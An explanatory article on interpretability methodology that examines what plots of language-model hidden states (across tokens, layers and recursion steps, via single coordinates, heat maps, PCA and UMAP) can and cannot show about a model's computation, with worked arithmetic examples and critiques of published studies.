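# What plots of a language model's hidden states can and cannot show about its computation

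## What do these plots show, and what claim is made from them?

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It produces many intermediate numbers along the way. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record and plot these numbers, and both researchers and hobbyists do. They typically put the numbers on the vertical axis and something resembling time on the horizontal axis, then read the curve as a record of the model's computation. Suppose a model receives the prompt 2\*3+1= and answers 7. Someone then shows a plot of its internal activity, points to a bump followed by a dip, and concludes that the model computed 6 first and then 7. That conclusion may be right, but to judge it we need to know what the numbers are, what the horizontal axis represents, and how much the person is claiming.

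### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens such as words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that an attention head at a given token can use information from that token and all earlier ones, while the MLP uses only the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token.

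The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A layer does not replace this vector; it adds to it. If h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the contribution of that layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) the contribution of its MLP, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running sum as the model's communication channel and call it the residual stream. It does no processing itself. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the state at any layer is the initial vector plus every update so far, and that the parts of the model can affect one another only through this stream. This is a good reason to look at hidden states. If a transformer computes the number 6 as a step toward 7 and uses it in a later layer, the 6 has to pass through the residual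 stream.

### Looped models

An ordinary transformer applies each layer once to produce a token. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes the hidden states through some or all of its layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly available model from July 2026. It has 22 layers and runs all of them twice, so it performs 44 layer applications but stores weights for only 22 layers.

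One pass through the repeated layers is a recursion step, and some models take many of them. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model known as Huginn, with two opening layers, a core of four that repeats, and two closing layers. At 32 recursion steps it unfolds to 132 layers. The state s starts out as random numbers, and at every step the core R receives both its own last output and e, the encoding of the text that the opening layers supply:

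s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)).

Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the model's number of iterations during training, so whoever runs it can choose how many to use.

Few people outside the field had reason to care about this research design until September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and that models built this way would reveal less of their thinking. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, identified the technique as recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues answered that the company had limited its use of the looped design so that the model's written reasoning stays legible. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra loops some of its layers, but stresses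 that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. He adds that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation in hidden states before the next token, as extra ordinary layers would. Still, when a model does more computation between written tokens, readers can follow less of it in the text and may be more tempted to infer it from a plot of the hidden states.

### Three axes that people call time

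The horizontal axis of such a plot may show tokens, layers or recursion steps. Information travels differently along each, and a curve that makes sense over one can mislead over another.

Attention carries information only forwards along the row of tokens. If each character of 2\*3+1= is its own token, the hidden states at the 3 can depend on 2, \* and 3, but not on the later 1. So the model cannot compute the product 6 before the 3, or the answer 7 before the 1. Once the model starts to write, it can also pass information forwards through the tokens it emits, since each one becomes part of its input. Unlike older recurrent neural networks, a transformer has no hidden state that it passes from one token to the next. Looping does not change this. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* describes the recurrence of looped models as running along the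 depth of the network, with nothing passing between positions beyond what ordinary transformers pass.

Some plots draw a line through the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer. Neighbouring points on that line do not feed directly into each other, although the line looks like a path that something has travelled. For example, the hidden states at the fourth and fifth tokens of a prompt after layer 10 are both computed from the states after layer 9, and a model reading a prompt ordinarily computes them in parallel.

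A line connecting states across layers is easier to justify than one across tokens, because each state at a given token is the previous layer's state plus an addition. Information also moves only forward through the layers, so layer 3 cannot use anything that layer 20 produces for the same token. A looped model removes this restriction by feeding the output of the last repeated layer back into the first for the next recursion step. Later tokens can also look back at these passes. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard implementations store keys and values, which attention uses to consult earlier tokens, separately for each layer and each loop. The distinction between tokens and layers also matters to engineers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) uses it to classify ways of giving a model more computation, since some methods add tokens and others repeat layers.

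The separation between tokens is a design choice. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each new token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers, which saved one or two recursion steps on average. Neighbouring tokens are directly linked in a model run that way.

In the running example, "6 first and then 7" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that 6 forms at an earlier token than 7, at an earlier layer of the same token, or in an earlier recursion step. These are different hypotheses about the model, and a plot over one axis gives no evidence about the other two.

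### The usual pictures

Every plot of hidden states leaves out nearly all of the values, because even a short prompt produces more than anyone can look at. Huginn's hidden state has 5,280 coordinates, so six tokens and 32 recursion steps give about a million values, even with only one state recorded per token at each step.

The crudest plots keep only one or a few coordinates of the hidden state and draw each as a line over tokens, layers or recursion steps. Such a plot is an activation time series, and it looks much like a recording from an electrode.

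Heat maps arrange hidden states in a grid, usually with tokens along one side and layers or recursion steps along the other, and colour each cell by some summary of the state. In *Finding the Words to Say*, Alammar (2021) coloured the cells by how highly each layer would rank a given output word, and presented the heat maps as clues to a model's "thought process". One example is the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", which has to continue with "are". In a six-layer model, the first five layers ranked "is" above "are", and only the last ranked "are" higher. Alammar asked whether the ability to get the verb right sits in that last layer or whether the last layer merely completes a process that runs through several, and his heat map is compatible with both.

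Other plots reduce each hidden state to its length (norm) or its distance from a reference state. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 recursion steps, took each token's final state as the reference, and coloured a grid by how far each earlier state was from it. The patterns varied considerably between tokens. The word "wrong" in the user's question settled slowly, the distance for "school" rose and fell before settling, and three identical dots in the same text behaved in three different ways. The paper says the model "deliberated" more on the slow tokens. The grid shows only that their states converged more slowly, and calling this deliberation is an interpretation. A plot of norms would have shown even less about this model, because Huginn rescales its state at the end of every pass.

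Other plots show projected paths, in which a statistical method reduces each state's thousands of coordinates to two, so that the successive states of one token form a path on the page. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the directions in which the recorded states vary most. Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's states along the first six such directions, two at a time, and found that some paths run to a point and stop, some drift steadily in one direction, and some circle, which they call orbits. Another method, UMAP, distorts the space to keep similar states close together. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the plus and times signs in short arithmetic prompts given to the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2. After the first attention block, the signs clustered by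 their position in the expression and by whether they were due to be evaluated first or second.

### From a curve to a computational step

People who say that a model "computes 6 first" usually mean that 6 is a computational step, an intermediate result that the model forms and that later parts of the model use. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the simplest form of this pattern, in which an attention head in the first layer adds its output to the residual stream and a head in the second layer uses it. But later layers don't have to use what earlier layers add. Elhage and colleagues observe that information stays in the residual stream until some layer actively removes it. A hidden state can therefore contain a number that plays no part in the answer.

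In some transformers, a plot would show the steps of the computation directly. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that theorists who construct a transformer by hand often let each layer write only to coordinates that still hold zero, so the network resembles a simple program that assigns each variable a value once. If a plot of such a network showed a coordinate changing from 0 to 6, the reader would know that a layer had written a 6 there. Trained models are not this orderly. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the layers in the first half of a 50-layer transformer have about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons have to share the stream.

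A plot may be asked to support any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The activity varies.
2. It varies with the task.
3. It carries the intermediate result.
4. Later computation uses that result.

For 2\*3+1, saying that the activity varies means only that the curve is not flat between the 2 and the equals sign. A flat curve would be very unlikely, because the tokens differ and every layer adds something to the hidden state.

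The activity varies with the task if the curve looks different when the model has something else to do, for instance when the prompt is 2+3+1 and there is nothing to multiply. This is a real finding if it holds over many prompts, but it doesn't establish the cause, because changing the task here also changes a symbol, and hidden states respond to symbols whether or not any arithmetic takes place. The clusters of plus and times signs in the work of Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues are evidence of this kind. They show that the activity at a sign depends on its role in the expression, but they don't show the value of any product.

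To carry the intermediate result, the hidden states have to contain 6 in a recoverable form, and they have to contain 8 when the prompt is 2\*4+1. The example suits this test because 6 does not occur in the prompt. In 1\*3+2 the product is 3, which is already in the prompt, so finding a 3 in the hidden states would prove little. Establishing the claim requires a decoding method, not just a curve. One such method is a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states. Another is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues used the logit lens on prompts like "2 + 3 \* 3 =", where the product is 9 and the answer is 11. The model answered 4,401 prompts correctly, and in 2,799 of them (63.6%) the intermediate result was the top-ranked word at some layer. That is a considerable share, but in the other 1,602 the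 intermediate result never ranked first. They excluded the 4,146 prompts that the model got wrong, so the figure does not show whether the intermediate result is also missing when the answer is wrong.

If later computation uses the stored product 6 to reach the answer 7, changing the 6 should change the answer. Suppose an experimenter could change the 6 to an 8 inside the running model without changing the prompt. A model that adds 1 to its stored product should then answer 9. Researchers attempt this kind of experiment with activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another. A model could fail this test and still be good at arithmetic. There are only 729 expressions of the form a\*b+c with digits from 1 to 9, few enough for a model to have memorized the answers, and it might produce the 6 and the 7 by separate routes.

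To say "it computed 6 first and then 7" is to claim that the model used both values, and in that order. The plots described above mostly show that hidden states vary, or at best that they vary with the task, and it is easy to mistake this for evidence of use. Geiping and colleagues avoid this mistake. They observed that the states of some tokens drift steadily in one direction, and wrote only that the model "could use" the drift to count its recursion steps. For the drift to be a counter, some later part of the model would have to use the count.

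## Why do the raw values of single hidden-state coordinates say so little?

The axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so a single coordinate need not have its own function. Suppose someone plots coordinate 1,234 of the hidden state while a model reads 2\*3+1=, and the curve jumps at the equals sign. We can pick other axes, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that gives the same answers while the curve for coordinate 1,234 looks completely different.

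### Rotating the hidden state

A layer takes in the hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and it adds its result back through a second matrix. So it works with mixtures of coordinates. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove what follows from this. Write the hidden state as a row vector h, the input matrix of a layer as W_in and its output matrix as W_out. Let Q be a rotation (strictly an orthogonal matrix, which may also include a reflection), so that its transpose Qᵀ undoes it. Now replace h by hQ and every input matrix by QᵀW_in. Then

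(hQ)(QᵀW_in) = hW_in,

and the inside of the layer receives exactly the numbers it received before. If we also replace every output matrix by W_outQ, the layer's contribution arrives in the rotated coordinates, where the model can add it to the rotated state. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, gets the same Q, and the output layer gets Qᵀ.

Normalisation complicates this a little. Before a layer takes in the hidden state, the model rescales it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which stays the same when the vector is rotated. It usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which does depend on the axes. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore fold the gains into the input matrix that follows, leaving the model's output unchanged. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As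 *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but the subtraction can also be folded into the neighbouring weights. In practice, engineers use SliceGPT to rotate models so they can shrink them, and *QuaRot* (2024) to rotate them so they can run with 4-bit numbers.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a small trained model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The model's prediction error, about 3.02 nats before the rotation, rose slightly, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

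We can see how rotation changes a plot using a hidden state with two coordinates. Suppose the state is (5, s), where s alternates between +1 and −1 from token to token, and we rotate it by 45 degrees.

| Token | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| first, third, … | (5, +1) | (2.83, 4.24) |
| second, fourth, … | (5, −1) | (4.24, 2.83) |

In the original plot, the first coordinate is flat and the second oscillates. In the rotated plot, both oscillate, in opposite directions. The two models compute the same thing, so which coordinate oscillates depends on the choice of axes. The oscillation is present in both plots, with the two states a distance of 2 apart, because rotations preserve lengths, distances and angles. The effect of rotation is more drastic with thousands of coordinates. A random rotation spreads a signal from one coordinate over all d coordinates, and Elhage,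 Lasenby and Olah expect each to receive about 1/√d of its size (1/64 for d = 4,096).

A probe retrained after the rotation should also work as well as before. In the Hugging Face forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, an independent researcher reported that rotating the hidden states preserved almost all decoding performance, and took this as strong evidence that the information lies in the geometry rather than in individual coordinates. A reply pointed out that retraining would restore a probe's accuracy either way, but that its accuracy can collapse if it keeps its old weights.

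### Axes that training makes special

In real models a few coordinates stand out, which would not happen if the axes were completely arbitrary. Large transformers have coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values at some point in the test text. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for values that follow a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. The coordinates of the hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3. After a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, as expected if the extremes lie along the original axes.

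The likely cause is Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights during training. Adam scales the step for each weight by a running average of that weight's own squared gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam after ruling out LayerNorm and finding strong evidence against rounding errors. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with plain gradient descent plus momentum, which treats all directions alike but took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Their model is very small, but *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar result, that a variant of Adam that does its averaging in rotated coordinates largely removes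 the outliers. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found the same dependence on coordinates inside attention heads. He started with two copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation within each head, and Adam made them diverge at the first training step.

So some axes are special, but this doesn't help much in reading a computation from them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. The outliers disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well, which suggests that the special axes are a side effect of training. A plot of the ten most active coordinates will mostly show these outliers.

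Unlike the hidden state, the neuron activations inside an MLP are tied to particular axes. An MLP multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the residual stream. The neuron activations are the numbers between the two matrices. Because the function acts on each number separately, rotating them before it and rotating back afterward can change the result. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

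Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters. They used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete", and looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that preserves the model's preference for the right verb form when all other units of the same type are set to their average values. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, which has the same axes as the residual stream. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. By this measure, neurons did as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few active features. A curve of a single MLP neuron is therefore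 more worth examining than a curve of a residual-stream coordinate. Even so, a plot of the neurons would not have shown which ones mattered. Arora and colleagues chose them by estimating how much each one contributed to the model's preference, then tested the choice by intervening on the model.

### Where spikes and slopes come from

A striking value has several possible causes unrelated to arithmetic, even when the coordinate is one of the special ones or the plot shows the length of the whole vector, which no rotation changes.

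Very large values often appear at the start of the text. In many models, every prompt starts with a special marker, and because attention carries information only forwards, the hidden state at that marker cannot depend on anything that follows. It is the same whether the prompt is 2\*3+1= or a recipe, so we can't learn anything about either prompt from a spike there.

Hidden states tend to grow longer through the layers, and this growth need not serve a purpose. If each update is at right angles to the current state and 0.3 times as long, it makes the state √1.09 times as long, an increase of about 4%. A model with 32 layers makes 64 such updates, one for each attention block and one for each MLP, which together make the state nearly 16 times its original length. A curve that climbs steadily through the layers may show only this growth.

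From token to token, a coordinate's value depends heavily on the identity of the current token, because its embedding is the first term in the running sum. It also depends on the token's position in the text. The reply in the Hugging Face thread lists other possible influences, including punctuation, line breaks and the special tokens that mark whose turn it is in a chat. These tokens appear where people expect one phase of thinking to end and another to begin. The original poster had labelled hidden states as "syntax-like", "decision-like" or "stabilization", and the reply recommended first checking how well position, punctuation and the model's confidence predict such labels without any hidden states. In one forum user's small, informal test of this kind on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a token's place in the generated sequence was already a strong predictor of labels for early, middle and late phases.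 The test is easy to repeat.

The plot can also change with the hook point, the place in the code where the software copies the hidden state. The length of the state grows with depth before normalisation, but RMSNorm without gains makes every state the same length, so a plot of length against depth becomes flat. With the gains applied, a coordinate may look large only because its gain is large. Some programs return the last hidden state already normalised. If the earlier ones are not, the curve ends in a jump caused by the normalisation rather than by a layer. Some software also counts the embedding as layer 0, so "layer 10" may refer to different layers in two plots.

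### Subtracting what position and token explain

Much of this can be removed by ordinary regression. Run the model on many prompts, record a coordinate x at one layer and one hook point, and fit

x = m + A(position) + B(token) + r,

where m is the overall average, A the average effect of each position, B the average effect of each token, and r whatever is left. The share of variance that remains is the sum of r² divided by the sum of (x − m)².

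Here is an invented example with four prompts, two of the form a\*b+c and two of the form a+b\*c. These are the values at the plus and times signs:

| | Times sign | Plus sign |
|---|---|---|
| Second token | 7.5 and 8.5 | 9.5 and 10.5 |
| Fourth token | 13.5 and 14.5 | 15.5 and 16.5 |

In a prompt of the form a\*b+c, the curve climbs from about 8 at the times sign to about 16 at the plus sign, just after the model has read both factors. Position and sign account for this rise, so it doesn't show that the product has appeared. The overall average is 12, position moves the value by 3 in either direction, the sign moves it by 1, and the remainder moves it by 0.5. The variances are 9, 1 and 0.25, so the remainder makes up 2.4% of the total. At a given sign in a given position, only this remainder can differ between 2\*3+1 and 2\*4+1, so only it could distinguish a 6 from an 8. It could also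 reflect the digits themselves, since the prompts differ in those too.

The example needs both forms of prompt because if every prompt had the form a\*b+c, the times sign would always be the second token, and no regression could separate the effect of the sign from that of the position. It is safer to estimate the averages on one set of prompts and calculate the remainder on another, since a regression with many tokens and few prompts will fit some of the noise. The share for the whole hidden state is calculated by adding the squares over all coordinates. This share does not depend on the choice of axes, but a coordinate with 20 times the variation of another counts 400 times as much, so it helps to report the share with and without the largest coordinates.

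### Smoothness that comes from addition

Curves over layers often look smooth, and successive states point in nearly the same direction. This is a consequence of how a transformer works. Let u be the update that a layer adds to the state h, again at right angles to h and 0.3 times as long. The cosine of the angle between the old and new states, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, is

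cos(h, h+u) = 1/√(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so a layer that added pure noise of this length would give the same cosine. (In looped models, a high cosine can also make the state look settled when it isn't.) The same argument applies to single coordinates. Suppose an update's values are unrelated to a coordinate's values across many texts, and their standard deviation is 0.3 times as large. The correlation between the coordinate before and after the update is then again 0.96. It is still 0.8 if the update's standard deviation is three quarters of the coordinate's.

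Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, make the most developed case for reading such curves. They borrow an approach from neuroscience that treats the activity of many neurons as one system moving through a space of possible states, and apply it to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the stream at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, at 64 points, before each attention block and each MLP. The values of most of the 4,096 coordinates, which they call units, correlated strongly from one point to the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They found this surprising because theory gives individual coordinates of the residual stream no special role.

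I think the surprise comes from confusing two properties of the axes, as the arithmetic above shows. The axes are arbitrary in that we can choose any set, but the model doesn't switch to a different set at every layer. *ARO* (2026) states that the embeddings, all layers and the output layer must share the same rotation for the computation to stay exactly unchanged. Every layer therefore adds to the same coordinates, and each coordinate stays correlated with itself across layers whichever axes we choose. The growth in magnitude that Fernando and Guitchounts observed, and the tendency of units to keep their sign, are also consistent with simple accumulation.

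The paper also plots each unit's value against its slope over the layers. The paths circle about 10.7 times on average, compared with roughly zero when the order of the layers is shuffled. But any quantity that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because the point moves right while the slope is positive and left while it is negative. Shuffling the layers destroys this link as well as the order in which the updates add up, so the comparison cannot show that the circles are part of a computation. A better control would keep the order and replace each update with a random one of the same size. The methods section also describes a test on texts with shuffled tokens, which could have shown how much the patterns depend on meaningful text, but the paper reports no result for it.

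One of their findings does not follow from addition alone. The mutual information between successive values of a unit, a measure of how much knowing one value helps predict the other, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. For bell-shaped data, the two would rise together. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model redistributes information across more dimensions. But the formula they print sums probability densities without multiplying by the size of the grid cells, and densities fall when values spread out. If their code also omits the cell size, growth in magnitude alone could produce the drop.

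Fernando and Guitchounts's perturbation test is stronger evidence, because it changes the model's activity. They reduced the states to two dimensions by PCA and laid a grid of points over that plane, typically ten by ten. For each grid point, they replaced the hidden state at a chosen layer with the corresponding state, then tracked the result at the next 12 places in the model where they recorded states. The paths tended to return towards the undisturbed path when the displacement was in the middle of the model (layers 7, 15 and 23), but often ended far from it when the displacement was at layer 0 or layer 31. They conclude that the model may correct errors through "stable computational channels".

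This shows that later updates depend on the state, since fixed updates would have left the displacement unchanged. It doesn't show what the path is for. The researchers started from a single sentence and measured recovery by distance between hidden states, not by whether the model's next word recovered. A state rebuilt from two components also lacks most of the detail of a real one, and they acknowledge that such jumps may not reflect how a model responds to subtler changes. They propose swapping in activity from another input. That would be more useful for 2\*3+1, because it would test whether the answer changes with the swapped activity.

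### When a curve measures something defined

A curve over tokens can still be informative if every point on it measures a quantity that someone defined in advance and checked against cases with a known answer. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) provide an example in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*. They wanted to know when a model is doing something complicated. The error in predicting the next token is a poor guide to that, because random text gives a large error even though there is nothing to work out.

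Their solution is an extra layer, the PHi layer, in the middle of the model. An encoder turns the hidden state h(t) at token t into a noisy code z(t), and a decoder rebuilds a hidden state from the code for the layers above. A predictor meanwhile guesses the code from the earlier codes alone. The PHi loss is the gap between the two:

PHi(t) = KL( q(z(t) | h(t)) ‖ p(z(t) | z(1), …, z(t−1)) ).

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes, p is the predictor's, and the KL divergence measures how much information the actual hidden state adds to the prediction. Training penalises both this divergence and the ordinary prediction error, so the code tends to drop information that doesn't help predict later tokens. Because the encoder is learned, it can compensate for a rotation of the hidden state, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

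Herrmann and colleagues first trained small models on four tasks. Three require little computation: reciting memorised sequences, continuing sequences from a few memorised automata (simple random generators of symbols), and predicting random tokens. In the fourth, every sequence came from a new automaton, and the model had to infer its rules from the examples. Only the fourth task gave a high PHi loss. Across 1,000 new automata, PHi loss was higher for more complex ones, and its correlation with complexity was 0.37 after controlling for prediction error. This is much better evidence than an unexplained curve, because the researchers knew each automaton's complexity beforehand.

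The results are weaker for a real language model. They added the layer to Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and unfamiliar code and literature gave higher PHi losses than software licences, multiplication tables or shuffled words. But they focused on layers 18 to 24 partly because the tasks differed most there, which makes the contrast look larger than it would at a layer chosen in advance. For written solutions to competition mathematics, the loss had a correlation of only 0.079 with difficulty, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance. They also report that the measure clearly fails when a random sequence occurs twice. The loss goes up because the model has to carry the sequence forward to copy it, so a high value can reflect a stored string rather than complicated computation.

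*Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, calls the earlier method invasive and unstable. It replaces the PHi loss with the difference between the predictions of the full model and a small add-on module, on the reasoning that a prediction a shallow network can match did not need much computation. As with the earlier method, a high value may come from new information in the current token or from the model's computation on it. The new measure's correlation with the complexity of the automata was 0.52 when the small module could also use the current token, and negative when it could not.

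The two measures also gave opposite results for correct answers. In the first paper, solutions with a higher PHi loss were more likely to be right. In *Multiple Token Divergence*, which used other models, correct solutions had lower values, and choosing the solution with the lower value from a pair picked the right one 67% of the time on the same kind of mathematics problems. The follow-up suggests that some models tend to oversimplify and others to overcomplicate. If so, we can't read a high value as a sign of good reasoning without first studying the model. Both measures also give only an amount, without showing what the model computed. A peak at the equals sign of 2\*3+1= could show that the model did something hard to predict there, but the peak would look the same whether or not the computation involved a 6.

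## Can smooth curves and clusters come from the analysis itself?

Smooth curves and clusters can come from the analysis itself, even when the data are pure noise. Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids the problem of arbitrary axes because it takes its directions from the data, so rotating the hidden states doesn't change the plot. But PCA also turns many slowly changing series into the same few smooth curves, and other steps of a typical analysis can produce clusters and correlations just as easily.

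### PCA of a random walk

PCA subtracts the average state and then ranks its directions, the principal components, by how much the states vary along them. Each component is at right angles to those before it and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible (Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*). The usual plot shows each state's position along the first two components.

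Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this plot looks like when the path is pure chance. In a random walk, each state is the previous state plus a random step:

x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t).

The steps ξ average zero and don't depend on one another. For a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position along component k is proportional to

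cos(πkt/n),

and the component holds a share of 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first component is half a wave running smoothly from one end of the walk to the other, and the second is a full wave. If we plot the second against the first, we get a clean arch. The third against the second crosses itself and encloses a loop. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves generally differed from the formula by less than the width of the plotted lines.

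A random walk gives a smooth curve because random steps in a space this large are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes the squared distance between two states almost exactly proportional to the number of steps between them. This holds for every such walk, and the shape of a PCA plot depends only on the distances between the states. The curve is an arch that turns halfway along the walk. If the path of the last token of 2\*3+1= through the layers also turns halfway, that is poor evidence that the model computes 6 before the turn and 7 after it. A random walk also puts 76% of its variance into two components, so a high share is poor evidence that the model works in a simple, low-dimensional way.

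If the steps of a random walk share a constant drift, the first principal component follows the drift and the others behave as they would without it. If something pulls the state back towards a point, the curves look less like those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a pull that removes a fraction α of the state at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the curves were almost unchanged at α = 0.0001, began to deviate at 0.001, and were unrecognisable at 0.1. We therefore can't use the formula alone to determine what causes the orbits in Huginn, whose states often converge.

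The two researchers studied a network's weights during training, not its hidden states. They found that in the middle of training, the path of the weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier, looked almost identical to a random walk, apart from extra variance along the first component. Yet the trained network classified 71% of its validation images correctly, so an arch doesn't prove that a process is noise, either.

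### Waves that no single series contains

Dyer and Kording's article is a commentary on a 2023 paper by Shinn, who described "phantom oscillations" in PCA, components that rise and fall repeatedly even though the data contain no oscillation. According to Dyer and Kording, phantom oscillations arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when the data contain shifted copies of a short signal.

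Michaels and colleagues had already found the second case in simulations for *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*. They simulated 200 neurons whose activity followed the speed of an arm movement, which rises and falls once. The delay varied across neurons, with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds. The first component looked like the activity of a typical neuron, but from the third component on, the curves resembled faster and faster waves that no individual neuron showed. PCA produces these waves because it has to combine a few fixed curves to reproduce a bump that occurs at different times in different neurons.

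This can easily happen with language models. Suppose a coordinate has a single bump at the equals sign. If the prompts differ in length, the bump falls at a different token position in each. PCA of these curves can give a component with two peaks, which someone might mistake for the arrival of 6 and then 7, although every prompt has only one bump. It helps to look at each prompt's curve before interpreting a component, and to align the prompts at the equals sign instead of the first token.

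### How clusters appear

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues plotted plus and times signs with UMAP. UMAP and the related method t-SNE are designed to keep nearest neighbours together on the page. t-SNE converts distances into the probability that two points are neighbours, then moves the points until the probabilities on the page match. UMAP links each point to a set number of nearest neighbours, pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. Both methods measure nearness relative to the local density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large. The distance between two clusters means little, and a continuous range of states can split into separate clusters. t-SNE can even group random points into clumps if its perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours it considers, is very low.

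States at successive layers resemble each other for the reasons given earlier, so both methods tend to place them along a smooth curve. A cluster may therefore contain states from a single prompt rather than states that share a kind of processing. Researchers can check clusters in the original space, for example by training a classifier on some prompts and testing whether it finds the same groups in others.

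Errors in preparing the data can also create clusters, as the forum thread *Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama* shows. The poster took several measurements for each generated token, including the length of the last hidden state, its similarity to the previous state, the curvature of the path and the model's uncertainty about the next token. The poster then clustered the tokens by these measurements and called the result an attractor map.

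Another user tried a small version of this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They generated 24 texts of up to 96 tokens, fitted the map on some of the texts, and used K-means to sort the tokens into five groups. K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the data fall into groups. One group consisted of the first token of every text, and another consisted of the second token of every text. The first token has no previous state to compare with, and curvature requires three states, so some measurements were missing for these tokens. The user had filled the missing values with zeros, and K-means treated the zeros as real measurements that all the texts shared. When the user left out the first two tokens of each text, both groups disappeared.

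Even after correction, the map's regions mostly reflected how far the hidden state had moved and how confident the model was, rather than the hidden vectors themselves. Clustering only by the measures of movement and confidence gave groups that matched the full map with a score of 0.85, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. Clustering by the hidden vectors alone scored about 0.05. The regions also carried over to new prompts, so a map can be reproducible even when its maker misinterprets it.

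The user then shuffled the region labels within each text. In the texts used to build the map, successive tokens shared a region 26.5% of the time before shuffling and 24.3% after. The gap was somewhat larger in new texts, where the rate fell from 28.0% to 23.5% for familiar kinds of prompt. This suggests a weak tendency to stay in a region, but the median stay was one token, which is brief for a region described as an attractor. The experiment was small and informal, but the shuffled-label test is worth copying.

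### Neighbouring tokens are not independent observations

Statistical tests usually assume that observations are independent, but each value on a smooth curve is largely predictable from the one before. If a coordinate and the model's confidence both happen to drift upwards over the same 50 tokens, those tokens provide closer to one independent observation than 50.

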